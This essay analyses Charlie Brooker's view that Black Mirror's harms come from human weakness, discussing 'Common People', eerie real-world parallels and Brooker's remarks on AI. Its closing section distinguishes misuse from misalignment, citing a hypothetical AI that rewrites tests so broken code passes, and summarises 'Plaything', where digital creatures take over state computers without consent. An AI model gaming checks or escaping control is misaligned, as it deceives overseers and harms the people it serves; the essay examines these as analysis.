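Brooker wrote "Common People" with Bisha K. Ali. Amanda, a schoolteacher, collapses at work with a brain tumour that her doctors call inoperable. A start-up named Rivermind offers to remove it and replace the lost tissue with a synthetic version that runs on the company's servers. The surgery is free, but her husband, Mike, a welder, must pay $300 a month to keep her alive.

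Netflix Tudum's *Let's Unpack That 'Perfectly Black Mirror Ending' to 'Common People'* (2025) describes how the terms get worse. The service covers a smaller area than the couple had believed, and a plan that works across North America costs another $500 a month. Amanda starts reciting adverts mid-conversation without knowing it, which makes it impossible for her to teach. Rivermind then introduces a premium plan, Lux, which adds sensations such as pleasure and serenity for a further $1,000. If each charge comes on top of the last, Lux costs $1,800 a month, six times what Mike agreed to pay.

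Amanda also sleeps more and more. Emily Herring, in *Black Mirror and the fight to keep corporations out of your brain*, quotes Rivermind's explanation that it is using Amanda's spare processing capacity to "help with the overall workload". When Mike mentions that they are trying for a baby, Gaynor, the company's representative, tells them a pregnancy would cost extra.

Mike takes on more shifts, then humiliates himself for paying strangers on a streaming site, where he eventually pulls out his own teeth. A workmate finds the videos and passes them round, and Mike attacks him and loses his job. A year later, Amanda is on the cheapest plan and sleeps sixteen hours a day. Mike buys her half an hour of Lux, and, with her serenity turned up, she asks him to end her life while she is "not there". He smothers her as she delivers an advert.

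Mike signs up without understanding the terms, and he loses his temper at work. These are faults, but a more careful man would have faced the same price rises, and refusing the operation would have left Amanda in a coma. Only a richer husband could have saved her, and being short of money isn't a weakness of character, so the narrow reading fails here. The NPR critics' account doesn't help much either, because Rivermind holds the new power, and people have long known that it is wrong to exploit the sick.

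The device itself seems to help Amanda at first, and the same tissue at a fixed price might have given her a long and ordinary life. But it depends on Rivermind's servers, so the company can change the terms after the operation. Winner distinguished the decision to adopt a technology from later decisions about its features, which he thought could matter just as much. If anyone could make an implant that worked without the servers, Rivermind could take much less away from her.

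Brooker told Netflix Tudum that he had noticed podcast hosts breaking off to pitch products, and that he had expected the episode to be funny. He did not set out to attack corporate pricing, but by the time he spoke to NPR he described the episode's subject as the degradation of technology services over time. He wasn't sure he could say the writer Cory Doctorow's word for this, "enshittification", on the radio. Herring calls Rivermind's changes textbook examples of it.

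In the same interview, on Michigan Public's site, Brooker connected the episode with his Alexa device, which had started showing him adverts. He said that customers feel "a real sense of indignity" when products change like this, and that all the premium and standard versions reminded him of the British class system. He also described getting a free upgrade to business class on a flight to America, then feeling instantly angry when he was back in economy on the way home. Companies that sell tiers of service profit from this human weakness. His Alexa and Amanda's implant have the same fault, since the seller changed the product after the customer had come to rely on it, but Amanda can't unplug her implant as Brooker can his Alexa.

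Rivermind makes money from every change, so "clumsy", Brooker's word in the Peabody podcast, doesn't describe it. Reviewers readily blamed the company. Exclaim! named corporate greed among the villains of the seventh series. Film Stories thought Brooker seemed angrier than he had for some time, and noted that viewers don't even get the satisfaction of watching Rivermind fail.

This partly answers Loeb, because the company has a name and a price list. But its public face is Gaynor, who is a Rivermind customer herself after an accident. Tracee Ellis Ross, who plays her, told Netflix Tudum that Gaynor is "part of the same system that she is perpetuating", and imagines her using the technology to shut off her feelings. Viewers never get to know whoever sets the prices. The couple plead with Gaynor, but they don't turn to a regulator, a court or other subscribers, so Hughes and Eisikovits's complaint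 applies to this episode too.

### How much "human weakness" can cover

"Common People" easily fits the broad reading, because greedy executives are human, and so are the officials who let a company raise the price of keeping a patient alive. But the broad reading also fits almost everything else. People design, sell and regulate every device, so a determined reader can find a human failing behind any harm. Someone thoughtlessly designed the bus that a disabled passenger couldn't board, the university chose to spend its money on the tomato harvester, and somebody must have made the robot dogs. If no plot could count against the claim, readers learn very little about any episode from it.

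Brooker doesn't seem to hold the claim in this form. He treats "Metalhead" as an exception, but on the broad reading it wouldn't be one, because the people who built the dogs would be to blame. He usually seems to mean that someone in the story does something foolish or cruel. In that case "Common People" ought to be an exception too. When he discussed it in 2025, he said that people cause the problems in "almost all" the episodes, which allows for exceptions, but he didn't say that "Common People" was one.

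The broad reading also removes most of the contrast between blaming people and blaming technology. Rivermind's executives act on their greed by selling an implant that can't work without the company, so a complaint about them is also a complaint about the product. It still matters whether someone changes the executives or the product. Winner observed that early choices are hard to undo later because they become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. Kinder executives at Rivermind could cut Amanda's bill immediately, but as long as her brain needed the company's servers, the next owners could raise it again.

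## Real events, AI and the limits of the claim

In September 2015, British newspapers printed an allegation that David Cameron, then prime minister, had put his genitals in a pig's mouth at a student initiation. The allegation came from an unofficial biography by Lord Ashcroft, a wealthy Conservative donor, and nobody substantiated it. It reminded people of Brooker because in the first episode of *Black Mirror*, "The National Anthem", a kidnapper forces a prime minister to have sex with a pig on live television.

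Brooker tweeted, "Shit. Turns out Black Mirror is a documentary series." According to Chortle's *'Turns out Black Mirror is a documentary'* (2015), he added that he had never heard the rumour about Cameron when he thought of the plot, and that the coincidence weirded him out. A fellow writer called him the new Nostradamus. Others pointed out that the fictional prime minister gives in as a last resort, to free a hostage, whereas Cameron had supposedly done it for a laugh.

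The episode's real origins were in television news. Brooker told the Peabody Awards podcast that he began watching hours of footage for a topical show around 2009, and saw broadcasters get worked up over trivial things while ignoring important ones. Then, during an election campaign, a microphone picked up remarks by the prime minister, Gordon Brown, after a voter had asked him about immigration. Brooker watched everyone chase the story, including the rolling news channels broadcasting it, and felt that no one was in charge. He combined this with a parody of *24*, a thriller whose hero constantly faces terrible choices against the clock.

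This account doesn't fit his usual explanation very well. Nobody in it misuses a device out of jealousy or fear. A channel that broadcasts all day has to fill the time, and its rivals have to keep up, so the result might have been much the same with wiser people in the newsrooms.

"The Waldo Moment", from 2013, has a stronger claim to have anticipated real events. Jamie, a failed comedian, provides the voice and movements of Waldo, a foul-mouthed blue cartoon bear who becomes so popular that he stands for parliament. Shortly before the fourth series, The New York Review of Books found the episode almost bizarrely prescient, and many people have connected it with Donald Trump. But HuffPost UK's *Charlie Brooker Reveals Boris Johnson Was His Muse For 'Anti-Politics Celebrity'* reports that in 2016 Brooker told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Waldo was loosely based on Boris Johnson, who had made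 his name as a buffoon on the comedy quiz *Have I Got News For You*. Brooker told another interviewer that being known as an oaf had protected Johnson from criticism.

Johnson was already mayor of London when the episode aired, so Brooker was exaggerating a career that was well under way. In Global Player's *Charlie Brooker on anxiety, AI and Black Mirror* (2025), an account of his interview with the podcast *The News Agents*, Brooker said he hadn't got the story right and perhaps should have made it a mini-series. But he thought it now looked "quite prescient" about people's hunger for something different and for disruption.

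### Satire and the news

By the autumn of 2016 Brooker was being asked whether there was any point in inventing nightmarish stories. VICE's interviewer suggested that satire might have to turn to intimate, personal stories. Brooker thought this quite possible "if reality starts outpacing the grotesqueness of the fictional world". After the Brexit referendum he had emailed Chris Morris, who made the spoof current-affairs series *Brass Eye*, to suggest a special edition. Morris replied that the method needed some form of authority to subvert. On that view, satire is harder both because events have become too strange and because a parody of a solemn newsreader depends on an audience that still takes newsreaders seriously.

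Around New Year 2018 Brooker told the *Bangkok Post* that the world was "like one long Black Mirror episode going on all year". He wondered how much bleakness people could take, and made parts of the fourth series more playful. In May 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, he told the *Radio Times* that he didn't know "what stomach there would be for stories about societies falling apart" (quoted in Yalcinkaya, 2020, *Charlie Brooker is taking a break from Black Mirror*). He wasn't working on a new series at the time. He later told *The News Agents* that he had been oddly calm, having worried about something of the kind for years. He wrote the sixth series towards the end of the pandemic.

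In 2020 Brooker doubted that anyone would want to watch stories of collapse. In 2025 he still thought that people were exhausted by the news, but he now also told *The News Agents* that it would be very difficult to "outpace" current politics with a political story. He also joked to a Netflix audience that the show was a welcome relief from the "three-dimensional dystopia channel" outside the window. In January 2026 he told Glassman that *Black Mirror* would return "just in time for reality to catch up with it".

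Most of these remarks are about politics and public life, and they suit a programme about people. The Cameron story needed no new technology, only a book and some newspapers, and Johnson became famous on an old-fashioned panel show. But the remarks don't show whether technology is a neutral tool. Finding out whether social media, for example, had made politics worse would require comparing similar electorates with and without it. A likeness between an episode and a headline is equally compatible with Brooker's view that people are the problem and with the view that their phones have made them worse.

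### Extrapolation and prediction

Brooker plays down the coincidences. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that the show gets credit for things that seem to have come true, when often he has taken something that already exists to its "most logically awful conclusion". He told Katwala the same month that the resemblances weren't so surprising, since he had been extrapolating.

Extrapolation in this sense means following a present trend to an extreme. A prediction is a claim about what will happen, and events can prove it wrong. Brooker made one in 2016. Before the American election, The A.V. Club's *Postmodern oracle Charlie Brooker thinks Trump is going to be president* reported that he thought Trump would win because Britain had just voted for Brexit. A Trump loss would have proved him wrong, but no event could have done the same to "The Waldo Moment", because it gave no date and no odds. Brooker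 also chooses the worst outcome on purpose, which helps him find a plot but would make his forecasts less reliable.

Brooker therefore deserves less credit than his admirers give him for the episodes that resembled later events, and less blame for those that didn't. Among 33 episodes, some resemblances were likely, and articles tend to cover only the matches. Still, he had to notice the right trends. He has said that he doesn't look for subjects in technology news, and pays more attention to how people behave with the things they own. "Be Right Back", which features a software copy of a dead man, dates from 2013, and he told Awards Focus in 2025 that it felt like a story someone would come up with now. He also had an unused idea that had already partly come true, and he wasn't sure he could still make it because it might look like "a retrospective documentary".

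Real products that resemble the show's inventions seem more relevant to the neutral-tool claim, but they don't settle it either. Brooker joked to the Bangkok Post that he should be billing Apple, Google and Facebook, since somebody launched an eerily similar product about five minutes after each episode. When Apple announced its Vision Pro headset in 2023, his instinct was that it was "so Black Mirror". The existence of such a product proves that it was possible and that somebody expected to sell it, but not that it hurts anyone or whose fault that would be. Brooker told The Irish Times that many of the show's inventions would be great if they existed.

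### What Brooker says about AI

Brooker's starting position on AI is much like his position on other technology. In the April 2025 NPR interview on Michigan Public's site, he said he could see its value as a tool "being operated and overseen by people". He worried that people might get "written out of the equation" emotionally, physically or financially, and then "we're in real trouble". SlashFilm's *How Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker Really Feels About AI* quotes him telling the Associated Press that AI is like the tools in Photoshop, which are powerful but useful only if a human ultimately operates them. He told Awards Focus that AI could be hugely beneficial in medicine and other kinds of analysis.

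His approval is therefore conditional, and the condition is harder to meet than it looks. An employer can operate and oversee an AI system well and still use it to replace paid staff. Brooker seems alert to this. At a festival in Sydney in 2023 he told The Latch that he wasn't there to argue against AI as a whole, but was concerned about powerful people who were already scheming to replace humans with it. That places the fault with the people who buy and deploy the system, so it requires the broad reading of human weakness. He also seems less reassured by history than he was. In 2019 he hoped that false news would pass like the disruption after the printing press. In 2025 he recalled that the press had made the monks who copied Bibles obsolete, and said of AI, "this feels different".

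Brooker thinks ChatGPT's attempts at *Black Mirror* scripts are derivative. In *Black Mirror's Charlie Brooker isn't worried about AI taking writers' jobs*, DeArmitt reports that he fears executives will feed writers' scripts to an AI and give notes on the rough video it produces.

He is more alarmed about fakes. In 2023 he told Katwala that his short-term worry was disinformation, "the unfunny end" of an AI-generated picture of the Pope in a puffer jacket that had fooled people that spring. He said some of the gatekeepers didn't seem to care, or were encouraging it. Two years later he told *The News Agents*, "If you can't tell what reality is, that's terrifying". He expected people to become either more sceptical or more gullible, and thought young people were better placed than older people to spot a fake. The effect on public argument bothered him most, because he couldn't see how people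 would solve a problem if they didn't agree that there was one. In the same month he said reality was "under assault" in Interview Magazine's *Black Mirror Creator Charlie Brooker on Drones, Rabbit Holes, and Broligarchy*.

Some of this is plainly the work of people with bad motives, such as a campaign that uses a working tool to deceive people with a fake video of its opponent. But the picture of the Pope in his jacket was a joke, and even harmless fakes can lead people to doubt genuine pictures. If millions of people each make a few silly images, trust may fall considerably even though none of them has done much wrong. The phrase "a weak human who messes things up" doesn't describe that situation well.

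Interview Magazine also asked him for his immediate reaction to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across almost all intellectual work, in a list of quick prompts that included pubs and rabbit holes. He asked if that was the moment when everyone becomes obsolete within an afternoon, outwitted by a "brain box", and said it might be better than what was happening at the time. He was joking about 2025 more than giving an opinion about AI. He doesn't seem to have said anything new on the subject in 2026, and his January interview with Glassman doesn't mention it.

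### Misuse and misalignment

Nearly everything Brooker has said about AI concerns misuse, meaning the harm people do when they use a working system for a bad or careless purpose. In "Joan Is Awful", from the sixth series, for example, a streaming service turns an ordinary woman's life into a drama, with an AI-generated Salma Hayek in the lead. The system does exactly what the company wants. Roberts and Dunn, in *Charlie Brooker says AI in Black Mirror could be used*, quote him saying that such technology could be used in a "frankly, terrifying way", which places the danger in how people use it.

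Misalignment is a different problem, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers and users did not intend. Suppose a company asks an AI system to fix a faulty program so that it passes a set of tests, and the system instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The person who gave the instruction may have been sensible and honest, and a better person might have got the same result.

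Brooker's claim covers misuse well enough, but it is much less useful for explaining misalignment. He traces harm to what somebody wanted or failed to think about, and he treats technology as a neutral tool, which would have no aims for anyone to get wrong. One could still blame the people who trained the system. But they might be neither greedy nor jealous, just unable to tell what their training had produced, and "weakness" is an odd word for that. His condition about oversight is more useful, since a supervisor who checked the work might notice the altered tests. However, the supervisor has to understand what the system is doing and be able to stop it, and Brooker hasn't discussed how people could ensure either.

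Brooker doesn't appear to have addressed AI misalignment beyond an aside in 2023. When Katwala asked whether he worried about AI as an existential threat, he said yes, "in as much as I'm worried about everything else". Later he wondered aloud what would happen if it went "all Skynet", a reference to the computer that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. He half remembered an article saying that this would take an afternoon, after which nobody could predict what such an intelligent machine would do. These remarks are too little evidence to attribute a view on misalignment to him.

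But he has written an episode that comes close to it. "Plaything", from 2025, is about Cameron Walker, a 1990s games journalist who writes for a real magazine that Brooker also wrote for. Colin Ritman, a brilliant programmer, shows him *Thronglets*, a game full of small digital creatures. Cameron takes a copy home and, on LSD, comes to believe that he can understand their language. According to Dexerto's *Black Mirror Season 7*, Ritman wipes the game, and when a man called Lump finds the creatures on Cameron's computer and starts killing them, Cameron strangles him.

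He spends the following decades giving the creatures more computing power, and eventually puts a device in his own head so they can draw on his brain. When the police question him, he draws a sort of barcode and holds it up to the camera in the interview room. According to Soap Central's *Black Mirror Season 7 Episode 4*, the episode ends with the creatures getting into the state's computer system, people starting to drop unconscious, and Cameron, delighted, holding out a hand to a fallen officer.

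Human weakness plays a large part in this. Lump is cruel and Cameron is obsessed, and a steadier man would not have given the creatures a way out. But the creatures also have a plan, which Netflix Tudum's *Let's Delve into Black Mirror's Ambiguous Ending to 'Plaything'* (2025) describes as merging with human beings and erasing emotions such as anger and jealousy. Ritman, who made them, had tried to destroy them, and the state never agreed to the plan.

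"Plaything" isn't a clear case of misalignment, because Cameron comes to want what the creatures want. Viewers also rely largely on him to interpret the creatures, and he is a murderer who learned their language while on LSD. Their plan is awkward for Brooker, who usually blames the trouble in his stories on fear, jealousy or weakness. The creatures propose to remove some of those failings from everyone at once, without consent. The episode ends with people on the floor, before viewers learn what has happened to them.
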